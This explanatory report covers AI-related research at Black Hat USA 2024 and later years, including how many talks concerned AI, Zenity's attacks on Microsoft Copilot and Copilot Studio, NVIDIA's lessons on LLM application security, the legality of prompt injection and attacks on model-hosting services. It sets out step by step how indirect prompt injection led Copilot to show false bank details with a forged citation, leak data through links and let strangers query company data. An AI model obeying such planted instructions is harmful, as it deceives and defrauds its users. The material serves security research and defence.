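# Generative AI at Black Hat USA 2024: the talks, the vendor claims and the press coverage

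## The conference and how much of its programme was about AI

Black Hat USA is an annual computer security conference in Las Vegas where researchers present newly discovered weaknesses in software, hardware and networks, and companies sell defences. Jeff Moss founded it in 1997. He also founded DEF CON, a hacker convention held in the same city in the same week. The 2024 edition of Black Hat ran from 3 to 8 August at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. The conference consists of several events, and the amount of AI in them varied a great deal, although people often remember 2024 as the year generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) took over the programme. Some of the best-known talks were about AI, including two by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity on Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

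### How the event is put together

The core of the conference is the Briefings, research talks that a review board selects. They take place over the last two days, and Black Hat (2024) announced a line-up of 102.

There were only two keynotes, one each morning, both open to all pass holders. The first featured three government cybersecurity officials: Jen Easterly of the US agency CISA, Hans de Vries of the EU agency ENISA and Felicity Oswald of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the second, Moss appeared with Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal. Black Hat also introduced four midday "Main Stage" talks that year. Two went to US officials (Easterly again, and the National Cyber Director, Harry Coker) and two to sponsors of the conference, Microsoft and ThreatLocker.

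The rest of the programme was more commercial or practical. According to Black Hat's guide for attendees, *Know Before You Go* (2024), the first four days were for Trainings, which are hands-on courses. The summits, one-day meetings for particular groups such as investors or chief information security officers, were also held on Tuesday 6 August, and most admitted people by approval only. The exhibition area, called the Business Hall, was open on the two Briefings days. It contained the exhibitors' stands, the theatres for sponsored sessions and the Arsenal, where researchers demonstrated open-source tools and answered questions about them.

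After the event, Black Hat (2024) reported more than 21,700 attendees, of whom more than 20,000 came in person and the rest registered to watch recordings. It also reported more than 100 Briefings, more than 120 sponsored sessions, 90 tool demonstrations and 400 exhibitors. Black Hat called the event record-breaking, which is true of in-person attendance but not of the total. For the 2023 event, Black Hat (2023) had reported 19,750 people in person and more than 22,750 altogether.

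A Business pass covered the keynotes, the Arsenal, the sponsored sessions and the Business Hall, but the Briefings required a separate pass. Someone could therefore spend both main days at Black Hat and hear a great deal about AI from vendors without attending any talk the review board had picked.

### What was new for AI in 2024

The largest addition was the AI Summit. Black Hat (2024) announced it in March as a one-day, in-person event on attackers' use of AI, AI in security products and securing a company's own AI applications. It came with an "AI Zone" in the Business Hall, where AI vendors could give demonstrations over the next two days. The AI Summit Series' *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA 2024 Sells Out* (2024) records that by 24 July the tickets had sold out and the organisers were doubling the capacity with more seats and more breakout sessions.

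Informa runs both Black Hat and the AI Summit Series, which it launched in 2016. The news that the summit had sold out therefore came from the seller, and it is hard to tell how large the demand was without knowing the number of seats. Some of the speakers also came from sponsors. Dave DeWalt, who chaired the day, runs NightDragon; Rachel Jin, who gave one of the keynotes, worked for Trend Micro; and Jim Kavanaugh came from World Wide Technology, the main sponsor. Other speakers came from elsewhere, including Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Matthew Knight, head of security at OpenAI, who closed the day. Still, the summit is better evidence of what attendees and sponsors would pay for than of where security research was heading. It was successful enough for Informa to repeat it. Black Hat (2024) said in October that it would add an AI Summit to its remaining events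 of the year, in Canada and Europe.

The second, much smaller novelty was an "AI Track Meetup" hosted by Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, a member of the review board. He mentioned it in Kudelski Security's *Black Hat USA 2024 Activities and Preview* (2024). People with a Briefings pass could meet there and talk about AI security. The meetup did not include research presentations, so it does not belong in a count of Briefings, although at least one list of the year's AI talks includes it.

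### Counting the AI Briefings

Most of the AI Briefings concerned large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment from the text so far. Many applications add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents when a user asks a question, then gives the LLM the passages it finds along with the question. This lets an assistant answer questions about last week's emails, which were not in the model's training data. An LLM by itself only produces text, but an application can act on that text by calling a plugin, code that fetches data or takes an action, such as looking up a calendar entry or sending a message.

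The fullest public list of the talks is *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, by the security newsletter tl;dr sec. It has 14 entries for Black Hat: 12 Briefings, the meetup and Microsoft's Main Stage talk. The list omits Bargury's two talks, which his company, Zenity, advertised on its event page, *Black Hat USA*. Including them brings the number of Briefings to 14.

For that figure, a Briefing counts as an AI Briefing if the main thing its speakers attack, defend, use or discuss is a machine learning system or the equipment for building and running one. It counts as a generative AI Briefing if that system is an LLM or another model that generates content.

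| Speakers | Subject | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Harang, NVIDIA | Lessons from securing the company's own LLM applications | Yes |
| Michael Bargury, Zenity | Weaknesses in bots made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Yes |
| Michael Bargury, Zenity | Abuse of Microsoft Copilot by attackers | Yes |
| Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar | Whether manipulating an LLM with crafted text (prompt injection) breaks US anti-hacking law | Yes |
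| Chris Wysopal, Veracode | Security flaws in code that AI writes | Yes |
| Bill Demirkapi, Microsoft | LLMs for handling reports of vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Hongfei Wang and colleagues, DBAPPSecurity | LLMs for tracking a hacking group's malware | Yes |
| Michael Kouremetis and colleagues, MITRE | Tests of how far LLMs can carry out cyberattacks | Yes |
| Sheng-Hao Ma and colleagues, TXOne Networks | A language model that analyses disguised malware | Yes |
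| Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik, Wiz | Attacks on services that host customers' models | No |
| Shachar Menashe, JFrog | Attacks on software for training and sharing models | No |
| Nathan Hamiel and three other panellists | Companies' responsibility for AI safety | No |
| Sara Farmer and colleagues | Automated defence of military networks and systems | No |
| Vasilios Mavroudis and colleagues | Backdoors in AI agents | No |

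Fourteen of the 102 Briefings, just under 14%, were about AI. Nine of them, about 9% of the programme, were about generative AI. The last two in the table concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This is a different branch of AI from chatbots. The TXOne team called its system an LLM, but it infers what a malicious program does and doesn't hold conversations, so a stricter count could exclude it and leave eight. A broader count could add the Wiz talk, because the services Wiz attacked host generative models among others.

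A Chinese document-sharing site's bundle of 82 slide decks from the conference, *2024年美国黑帽大会(Black Hat USA 2024)嘉宾演讲PPT合集(共82套打包)*, allows a partial check on how many AI Briefings are missing from the table. Nine of the table's 14 Briefings have a recognisable deck in the bundle, and seven of those nine are also on the newsletter's list. If the newsletter included about seven in every nine AI Briefings, the 12 it listed imply a total of roughly 15. This estimate is rough because the samples are tiny and the two collections may miss the same talks, but it does not suggest that many talks went uncounted.

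A looser rule would raise the figure. The same bundle contains four decks on the edge of the subject:

- insecure file formats, including those for saving trained models;
- ways to establish whether content is authentic in an age of deepfakes;
- machine learning inside an operating system's kernel, as a means of isolating code that attackers could exploit;
- account takeovers on platforms that connect services to one another, LLM services among them.

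Including all four brings the total to 18, or a little under 18%. That may be too high, because a deck's presence in the bundle doesn't prove that the talk was a Briefing. The bundle also has decks on cyber insurance, which probably come from a half-day "micro summit" on the subject. Counting everything in the official "AI, ML, & Data Science" track wouldn't help either, since Black Hat describes the track as including research beyond AI.

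More than four-fifths of the Briefings were about subjects other than AI under any of these rules. Alon Leviev of SafeBreach showed how to use Windows Update to return a computer's components to older, vulnerable versions. Fabian Bäumer of Ruhr University Bochum presented an attack on SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Other Briefings covered browsers, phone chips, 5G networks and ransomware gangs. When Black Hat announced the line-up, it highlighted three Briefings, on smartphones, Apple's USB-C controller and chargers for electric cars.

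### Why reporters could count "a few dozen" sessions

Fortune reported "a few dozen sessions" on AI at the conference, a reasonable figure if it includes more than the 14 Briefings on the subject. There was also the meetup and a Main Stage talk in which Ann Johnson and Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft discussed threat intelligence and AI. The AI Summit's organisers named six more talks and panels on AI in their July announcement, including a breakout session on defending against cloned voices. These bring the total to 22, not counting the rest of the summit's programme, the Arsenal or the roughly 120 sponsored sessions. Sponsors also ran talks at their own stands. The networking company F5, for example, used Black Hat's page of sponsor activities to advertise lightning talks on AI governance and the secure delivery of AI applications.

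Fortune's description of one AI session as a keynote is harder to reconcile with the programme. Black Hat billed its two keynotes as covering global democracy and the future of privacy. AI may well have come up in both, but neither was a talk about AI. The AI Summit had its own keynotes, including Jin's and Knight's, so the description is defensible if Fortune meant a speech there. If it meant a Briefing or a Main Stage talk, the description is wrong and makes the session sound more central to the conference than it was.

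### Three conferences in one week

The amount of AI at Black Hat can also look larger than it was because the conference shares its week with DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller community conference. Attendees call the three together "Hacker Summer Camp". In a combined summary, the newsletter tl;dr sec counted more than 60 AI talks across them. Fewer than a quarter, 14, were at Black Hat. Another 15 were at BSidesLV, and more than 30 were at DEF CON, whose programme includes a main track and over ten "villages", areas with their own talks on a single subject.

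Several pieces of research that would fit easily into an account of Black Hat 2024 were presented at DEF CON or BSidesLV instead. ConfusedPilot, by Ayush RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, was a DEF CON talk. The researchers placed a malicious document among a company's files, and Copilot and other RAG systems then answered employees' questions with false information, even after someone had deleted the document. Meta's researchers also spoke at DEF CON about how they attacked their own Llama 3 model to find its faults, according to tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*. BSidesLV included a study by Fred Heiding of Harvard and others of an LLM system that writes and sends phishing emails without human help.

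Some coverage still treated the week as one event in 2026. A headline in SC Media UK's *AI agents and cybersecurity threats dominate discussions at Black Hat* described both Black Hat and DEF CON as focused on the same subject.

### Other years

The number of Briefings has changed little. There were 98 in 2023, and *Hacker Summer Camp 2026*, a study of talks at the three conferences by the code-security company Semgrep, puts the 2025 total at 110. For 2026, Black Hat (2026) announced "over 100". These totals are not broken down by subject, so they do not show what share of each year's Briefings was about AI. Comparing other years with the 14% of 2024 properly would require applying the same rule to their abstracts.

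The organiser's presentation of the programme can be compared across years, and AI has become more prominent in it. Black Hat (2025) recorded the second edition of the AI Summit, and The AI Summit Series' *The AI Summit at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) announced a third. None of the three Briefings highlighted in 2024 was about AI, but "AI & Autonomous Threats" came first among the four themes of the 2026 line-up. By 2026, Zenity, whose co-founder had given the two Copilot talks, was a conference partner. One of the two people Black Hat named under the AI theme was Heiding, who had presented his phishing research at BSidesLV two years earlier.

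## Prompt injection and data leaks in Copilot and other LLM applications

Several of the best-known attacks at Black Hat 2024 used prompt injection, which means getting an LLM to follow instructions its developer did not intend it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types those instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places them in an email, document or web page, and the LLM follows them when it reads that content for someone else.

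### Why prompt injection works

An LLM application combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has retrieved into a single prompt. In *Practical LLM Security*, Richard Harang of NVIDIA (2024) pointed out that nothing in this process separates instructions from data, so anyone who can get text into the prompt can influence the output.

He gave the example of asking an LLM to translate into German a sentence that said to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. One response gave the answer, 12, another translated the sentence, and a third did both. LLMs choose each word fragment partly at random, so an attack that usually fails will eventually work if the attacker can keep trying.

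The two forms of prompt injection differ in whom they harm. In an interview for TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang said that someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, or talks it out of its restrictions, sees the response they were trying to get. Indirect prompt injection lets an outsider influence what another user sees.

### How an email could redirect a payment

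Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant that answers questions from a user's own email, chats and files. In Michael Bargury's talk on it, the clearest example of indirect prompt injection was a payment fraud:

1. The attacker emails an employee a message that gives the attacker's bank account as a supplier's and contains instructions for Copilot. The employee does not have to open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details. Copilot searches the mailbox and files, and retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine documents on the subject.
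3. Copilot adds what it found to the prompt. The instructions in the email tell the model to use the attacker's details and disregard the other sources.
4. Copilot answers with the attacker's account number beside a reference to a genuine file, and the employee sends the money.

The citation makes Copilot's answer convincing. Bargury (2024), in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, explained that search results reach the model as ordinary text in the prompt, so an email that imitates them can also change which source Copilot cites. An employee who opened the cited file would presumably find a different account number, but Bargury sarcastically suggests in the slides that people rarely check.

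The attacker has to guess the topic of the employee's question, but not its exact wording. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury wrote that guessing the topic was easy because Microsoft suggests questions to users, starting with a request to summarise their email. Schwartz called the payment attack a direct prompt injection in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (2024). By the definitions above, it is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the victim's Copilot.

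### Which attacks needed a compromised account

Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists six recorded demonstrations of attacks. An outsider could carry out three of them, and the other three required control of an employee's account.

| Demonstration | Attacker's starting point | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing false bank details beside a genuine reference | Outside the company | A related question from the victim, then a payment |
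| Sending the victim to a phishing site | Outside the company | A related question, then a click and a password |
| Finding sensitive data and leaking it through Bing search results | Outside the company | A related question, then a click |
| Writing phishing emails to all of the victim's collaborators | In control of the account | Recipients who fall for them |
| Writing a single phishing email with Copilot's help | In control of the account | A recipient who falls for it |
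| Reading confidential content while evading data-loss controls | In control of the account | Nothing more |

In one version of the data leak, Copilot looked up whether a company's quarterly earnings had passed a certain figure and chose between two links according to the answer. If the user clicked the link, the attacker learned only that yes-or-no answer. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the attack depended on tricking the user into clicking.

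Fortune described the last demonstration in the table more broadly than Zenity did. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, wrote that Copilot relayed information the user had no permission to view. Zenity described bypassing confidentiality labels and the rules that stop sensitive material from leaving a company, which is different from opening files that the account could not open.

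Copilot mainly saves time for an intruder who has already compromised an account. Bargury's tool, LOLCopilot, finds the people the victim works with, looks up the latest exchange with each and drafts a reply in the victim's style. The security company Barracuda ran a similar controlled test, described in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026). The test started from one employee's account and ended with control of the chief executive's account and a fraudulent transfer of a quarter of a million dollars.

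### Was it remote code execution?

Remote code execution (RCE) lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. Bargury argued that the three outsider attacks were equivalent to RCE and called them "remote copilot execution", or "~RCE". He compared the two on three requirements: an outsider must be able to get data into the system, the system must treat that data as instructions, and those instructions must be able to do damage.

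The attacks met the first two conditions. An email, Teams message or calendar invitation was enough to reach Copilot, and its text could control the response. The third condition depended on how a company had set Copilot up. By default, Copilot could search the user's data, search Bing and write an answer, but it could not visit websites. To send an email or change a record, it needed a plugin that someone had added. Without a plugin, every demonstrated attack by an outsider relied on the victim to click or pay, and none let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The comparison is therefore fair about who controlled Copilot, but it exaggerates the damage possible with the default settings of August 2024.

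Zenity's researchers returned to Black Hat in 2025 with *Pwn the Enterprise*, in which they reported attacks that needed no click. They said the problem had got worse because companies now had agents, which are LLM applications that take actions as well as answer questions.

At Black Hat 2026, Ori Lahav and Dan Avraham of Rubrik Zero Labs used prompt injection as one step towards RCE in the ordinary sense of remote code execution. Callahan's *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class* (2026) reports that hidden text in a Word document got past Copilot's safety checks. The researchers then used a conventional flaw in Microsoft's cloud software to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. They could send prompts to the victim's Copilot, with all of the victim's access, and read the replies. Microsoft had patched the flaw that June and paid a $48,000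 bounty. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other Copilot flaws, including ways to leak data and to make an attack persist. The blogger reported them to Microsoft in 2025, and the company has patched them too.

### Microsoft's defences and its response

Bargury said his team had found ten security mechanisms in Copilot and that all of them failed to prevent the attack. His slides include these:

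- blocking direct file uploads;
- deflecting suspicious questions;
- ending a conversation that looks like an attack;
- giving an answer the confidentiality label of its source;
- limiting web access to Bing;
- keeping web addresses and images out of answers.

The count is Bargury's own, and the defences gave some protection. An application that displays images from any address can leak data without a click, because fetching the image sends information to the attacker's server. Microsoft had blocked this method, which is probably why Bargury's leak needed Bing and a click. Labels protected less, because companies leave many files unlabelled and Teams messages never carry labels.

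He was more pessimistic about filters that look for malicious instructions. If Microsoft blocked the wording he had used, he expected to need a few hours at most to find another that worked. He proposed that companies monitor Copilot's behaviour for signs of an attack, as security software does with malware, and he criticised Microsoft for giving them too little information to do so. Zenity, which sells protection for these tools, would benefit from that change. Zenity (2024) had announced a product for securing Microsoft 365 Copilot three months before the conference. By September 2025 it was working with Microsoft on security controls for Copilot Studio, according to TechIntelPro's *Zenity Enhances Copilot Studio with Secure AI Agent Integration* (2025).

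Microsoft thanked Bargury and said it was working with him on the problems. Phillip Misner, its head of AI incident detection and response, compared the risks to those of "other post-compromise techniques", in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024). That comparison fits the three demonstrations that began with a compromised account, but not the three that began with an email. In a second statement, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy*, Microsoft said the methods required either a prior compromise or social engineering (manipulating a person). This fits the payment fraud better, since the employee has to believe Copilot's answer. However, the employee gets the false information from the company's own assistant, so training staff to distrust strangers' emails is little help.

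### Bots that strangers could use

Bargury's other talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), was about Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for employees to build their own chatbots without writing code. The talk follows Jill, a fictional finance employee who builds a bot to answer her colleagues' repetitive questions. Most of the fifteen problems are unsafe settings or easy mistakes, and many don't require prompt injection.

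Two of the settings are especially dangerous together. Jill can let the bot use her identity, so it looks things up with her access rights whoever is asking, and she can publish it without a login. Anyone on the internet who finds the bot can then query company data as if they were Jill. Prompt injection adds to the danger because the bot by default used the visitor's input to decide which data to consult, so a malicious visitor could steer it towards other tables. The bot could ask for confirmation before a destructive action, but this option was off by default.

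Microsoft's original defaults encouraged the worst combination of settings. Bots were published to the web without a login, and for many months they used their maker's identity by default, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024). Microsoft changed the login default after Zenity reported it, but the change did not protect bots that were already published. Microsoft also gave administrators new controls, such as the ability to stop employees from making public bots, as Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) reported.

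Bargury said a scan of the internet had found tens of thousands of open bots, but an open bot is not necessarily leaking secrets. Zenity's *BlackHat 2024 in review* (2024) acknowledges that some bots belong on the public web, such as one that helps customers use a website.

Zenity's other estimate is harder to accept. PC Gamer reported its claim that the average large US enterprise had 3,000 such bots and that 63% of them were discoverable online, but gave no basis for either number. Together they imply about 1,900 discoverable bots per company, or more than 900,000 across the Fortune 500 alone, which is far more than the tens of thousands. The scan may have missed most of them, or "discoverable" may include bots that ask for a login, but the 63% is not a reliable measure of how many bots a stranger could use. It is also easy to confuse with the 62% of copilots and low-code apps in which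 Zenity (2024) found vulnerabilities, using data from large organisations.

Later tests found that even Copilot Studio bots meant for public use could be exploited. In 2025 Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity built a customer-service agent modelled on a real one at the consultancy McKinsey. Through a series of emails he got it to send him the contents of its customer database, according to a press report reproduced by mbgsec (2025). He said there was "no filter between the LLM and its tools". Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that had permission to edit reservations. A customer could use direct prompt injection to make it cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

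Zenity Labs had advised administrators to watch the audit logs, but for at least four weeks in 2025 Copilot Studio did not record certain changes to a bot's sharing, login or publication settings. Microsoft fixed this by October, but Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that logging had become unreliable again for two of the four affected types of event.

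### What NVIDIA found in dozens of applications

Bargury examined one company's products, while Harang drew on the dozens of LLM systems that NVIDIA's security staff had helped to test. Most of Harang's examples were RAG applications. He did not say how often each problem occurred, so his talk is better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than of which problem is most common.

Some of the leaks needed no skill, because employees are bad at setting permissions on documents. A confidential file that nobody knows about may stay private for years only because it is hard to find, but a RAG application searches well enough to find it. Harang suggested using the application to locate badly protected files, and blocking its access to messy document stores until someone had cleaned them up.

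Another leak came from guardrails, the filters or instructions meant to stop an application from accepting or producing certain content. If a company blocks all mention of a secret project, a user who guesses at names gets "I don't see any references" for each wrong guess and a refusal for the right one, which confirms that the project exists. Harang considered guardrails useful for moderating conversations but weak as security. The dependable way to prevent a model from revealing a document is to give it no access to that document.

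Logs can expose data that is carefully restricted elsewhere. In his example, a manager keeps interview notes on a laptop and asks a cloud LLM to summarise them. The service's logs then hold the summary and long extracts from the notes, so anyone who can read the logs can read about the candidates.

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to make an LLM write a link with harmless-looking text and an address that contains information from the conversation. When the user clicks the link, the information goes to the attacker's server. Harang advised showing the full address and restricting links to known sites.

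The most serious case was remote code execution (RCE). An application let users ask questions about a set of data, had an LLM write Python code to answer them, and ran the code. It checked that questions were on topic and allowed only a limited form of Python. Harang's colleague Kai Greshake wrote a prompt with several layers, each of which defeated a different stage, and the last ran a command on the server. Bargury's Copilot attacks did not do this kind of damage, which was possible here because the plugin had too much power. NVIDIA blocked the release in the short term. Its longer-term answer was to run such code in a temporary sandbox, where Harang said an attacker would have a shell for 30 seconds with no external network.

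All of his advice follows from treating an LLM's output as if an attacker had written it. When that output reaches a plugin, a database or a user's screen, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. Developers should check the data there as they would check input from the internet. A weather plugin, for example, should accept the name of a place and reject anything else. These checks do not prevent prompt injection, but they limit what a successful injection can do.

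Harang returned in 2025 with his colleague Becca Lynch to apply the same rule to agents. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, they told developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed (Lynch and Harang, 2025). In one of their examples, a programmer asks an agent to resolve the open issues in a software project. Anyone can file an issue on a public project, so an attacker can file one with instructions to download and run a malicious program. The more freely an agent chooses its next step, the harder it is to trace where the attacker's text has gone. They recommended giving agents as little autonomy as the job allows and asking for human approval when untrusted data reaches a sensitive tool.

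They were more willing to accept false answers, and recommended citations and user education to deal with them. Bargury's payment fraud is a problem for that advice because he also falsified the citation. Citations help if users open the source, but many won't, which is why the attack was dangerous.

### Whether a jailbreak is a security problem

Harang called jailbreaking "still not a security issue", unless "you really squint hard". This follows mostly from his definition of security, which covered properties such as a system's confidentiality and integrity. A user who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive has not gained access to anyone else's data. Harang considered ethics, fairness and trustworthiness important but separate, and left them out of the talk.

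The remark comes from the part of his talk about LLMs on their own, and it doesn't apply to LLMs with tools. In the cases of Greshake's prompt and Tenable's free holiday, users got around an application's restrictions, and both were plainly security failures. Whether such a bypass is a security failure depends on whether the application can do something the user is not allowed to do.

A jailbreak can do harm even if it breaches no system, and the conference's panel on AI safety took this wider view. The panelists were Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, Amanda Minnich of Microsoft, Nikki Pope of NVIDIA and Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind. According to the abstract in tl;dr sec's list, they rejected the idea that AI safety matters only to people who fear human extinction, and held that companies are responsible for harm to their users as well as to themselves. On this view, a chatbot that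 gives a user dangerous advice has failed, even if nobody attacked it and no data leaked. Harang's narrower definition helps a security team decide what to fix, but someone else in the company then has to deal with the other harms.

### Whether prompt injection is illegal

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, the security researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and the lawyers Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney examine whether different types of prompt injection count as hacking under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has.

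It is hard to decide what an LLM user is authorised to do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Chatbot users can type whatever they like, and a sentence in the prompt may be all that marks information as off limits. The speakers argued that the Court's test is hard to apply to LLMs and that tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions may break the law, though they also thought narrower readings plausible.

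The speakers worried mainly about researchers who test LLMs in good faith, because they use the same techniques as attackers and a company that disliked their findings could threaten to sue. OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of using "deceptive prompts" to hack ChatGPT, in the newspaper's lawsuit against it. The speakers wanted legal protection for good-faith testing. Siva Kumar had a professional stake in the question, as he also led Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems. An article in Lawfare three months earlier had taken a firmer position, arguing that manipulating an AI system by prompt injection can be a cybercrime.

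Indirect prompt injection poses another legal problem because the sender of a malicious email never logs in to the victim's account. Copilot does the searching, with the victim's authorisation. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a later article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that such attacks fall into gaps in cybercrime law.

Courts have begun to apply the Act to AI agents, though in a case that did not involve prompt injection. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to win its claim under the Act. Perplexity's Comet agent had shopped on Amazon from inside customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customers had asked for this, but that Amazon's terms restricted agents to the public parts of its site.

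## Malicious models and the machine learning supply chain

Developers rarely build a machine learning system from scratch. They download trained models and datasets, often from the sharing site Hugging Face, and use other people's software to train, store and run them. An attacker who tampers with one part of this supply chain can reach the people who depend on it. Several Briefings in 2024 covered such attacks, most of which didn't need prompt injection.

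### Why loading a model can run its author's code

A trained model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. To share a model, a developer saves it to a file, which is called serialization. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include a call to any Python function. If an attacker adds a command to a pickled model, the victim's computer runs it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

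This danger was already old by 2024. Zhou's (2024) slides for Black Hat Asia cited a 2011 Black Hat talk on exploiting pickle. According to JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), the written version of Shachar Menashe's Briefing, most model formats then in use could run code when loaded, so avoiding pickle was not enough. JFrog's researchers showed this with a model in the Keras H5 format that opened the calculator program when they loaded it.

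The safetensors format stores a model's weights and a description of their layout, but no executable code. This protects only the weights, and a model or dataset on Hugging Face can also come with Python scripts. Until mid-2024, the site's own library ran a dataset's script by default. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 JFrog found a fake Llama model whose scripts stole passwords and keys. The scripts ran before any weights loaded, if the user had allowed code from the model's author. A second version contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

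Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided to scan the files and label dangerous ones, because so many people still used the format. In October 2025 VirusTotal, which analyses files for malware, announced that it would work with the site on detection. Scanners still miss some malicious models. A 2026 DEF CON poster published by AI Village describes a tool that monitors models as they run and found 41 malicious ones on Hugging Face. One of them gave its author remote control of the user's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times without the site's scanners detecting it.

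### From an uploaded model to other customers' data

Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the cloud security company Wiz studied services that run models for paying customers. These services put many customers on the same machines and separate them with containers, which isolate programs that still share one operating system. The attacks followed the same outline:

1. Upload a model or a training job that contains the attacker's code.
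2. Use the service normally, so that its machines run the code.
3. Find a gap in the isolation around the container.
4. Go through it to other customers' models, data or requests, which is called cross-tenant access.

Wiz copied GPT-2, an early language model, added code to it and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a pickle file. The site ran such files even when its scanner had marked them as dangerous. From the container where the model ran, the researchers could query an Amazon service that supplies credentials to the underlying machine. They used those credentials to list the containers on the cluster, the group of machines that ran the service, and to obtain secrets such as keys. They also attacked Spaces, where customers host applications. They ran code while Hugging Face was building their application, which let them reach a store of application images that several customers shared, and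 found they could overwrite every image in it.

Replicate's containers were harder to leave. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the researchers' container shared a network with another container, which had an unencrypted connection to the queue of customers' requests. The researchers did not have the queue's password, but the other container had already logged in, so they inserted commands into its connection. They took a request out of the queue, changed the address Replicate would send the results to, and put the request back. Their server then received the prompt and the answer, and could change the answer.

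SAP AI Core lets customers run their own code by design, so the second step required no flaw. A network filter was supposed to keep that code away from SAP's internal systems. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, SAP stopped customers from running programs as the administrator but not under the filter's own user ID, 1337, which the filter exempted from its rules. Once past the filter, the researchers found customers' files on storage with no password and a deployment tool that accepted commands from anyone. They used the tool to make themselves administrators of the cluster.

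| Service | What Wiz demonstrated | What an attacker could have done next | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Access to secrets on the cluster; write access to a shared image store | Read private models; replace customers' applications | Fixed the flaws and separated the areas that run models more strictly |
| Replicate | Interception of a request in a shared queue, and a changed answer | Do the same to any customer; query private models | Encrypted internal traffic and removed network privileges from model containers |
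| SAP AI Core | Control of the cluster; a listing of customers' files; access to stored cloud keys | Steal or alter models and data; enter customers' other cloud accounts | Issued a first fix in February 2024, which Wiz bypassed, and fixed everything by 15 May |

Replicate put defences in place within 24 hours and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a company post by nickstenning.

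Wiz described its results more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of their talk, *Isolation or Hallucination*, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2024) said they had reached customers' private models, datasets and prompts. The clearest proof of cross-tenant access is the Replicate attack, which the researchers planned around a second account of their own to avoid touching a customer's data. For Hugging Face, Wiz said in its original post only that its researchers "could gain" such access, but says in its incident database that they did. Ben-Sasson went further in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024): "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts".

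Wiz also said that no customer data had been compromised at Replicate or SAP. Both statements can be true if the researchers could open the files but did not take them. The technical accounts support that reading, since they show keys, permissions and lists of files, not millions of opened models. The abstract also says that Wiz could have put backdoors in popular models. The researchers had the write access to do this at Hugging Face and SAP, but they did not describe altering anyone's model.

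Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, concluded that containers alone are too weak a barrier between customers, and the company's research the following year supported him. Black Hat's *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's chips. The flaw let an attacker escape from a container to the machine running it. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reported using it against more than ten cloud providers. The damage depended on what other barriers each provider had placed behind the container. At Microsoft's Azure, they gained no access to other customers. At Replicate, they reached a limited amount of data and the company detected them. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they could reach every customer's models and secrets.

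### Flaws in the software companies run themselves

Many companies use software called MLOps platforms to train, store, share and deploy models on their own machines. JFrog's researchers studied six popular open-source platforms and disclosed flaws that received more than 20 CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

JFrog separated inherent flaws from implementation flaws. An inherent flaw comes from the way a format or process works, as with pickle. It has no patch and usually no CVE, so users have to know about the danger and avoid it. An implementation flaw is a mistake in a particular program, which its developers can fix.

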